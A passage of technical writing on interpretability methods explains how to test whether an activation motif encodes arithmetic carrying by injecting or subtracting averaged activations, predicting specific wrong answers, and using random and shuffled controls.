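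For a motif, simply swapping two members is a poor test. They are close by definition, so the swap changes little whether or not the model uses them. It is better to isolate what the members share and put it where it should cause a specific error. Suppose a search finds a motif for carrying:

1. Average the members step by step, and subtract the average of other windows with similar tokens that involve no carrying.
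2. Add the result to a sum that needs no carry, at the same layer. If the motif represents carrying, 13 + 25 should come out as 48 instead of 38.
3. Subtract it from a sum that does need a carry. The answer to 27 + 35 should change from 62 to 52.
4. Repeat both steps with a random pattern of the same size, and with the motif's own steps in shuffled order.

Writing down the predicted answers beforehand matters because almost any large change to the activations will alter the output somehow. The shuffled version tests the main claim of a motif search, that the order of the activations matters. In the robot experiments described earlier, most of the effect remained after shuffling. The grafts in small recurrent networks replaced only one state at a time.

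A failed removal is harder to interpret than a successful one. If the model has already written "carry 1", it can read the carry from the text. Attention in earlier layers may also have passed the information to later tokens before the edit. Sums without written working avoid the first problem, and editing several layers at once reduces the second.
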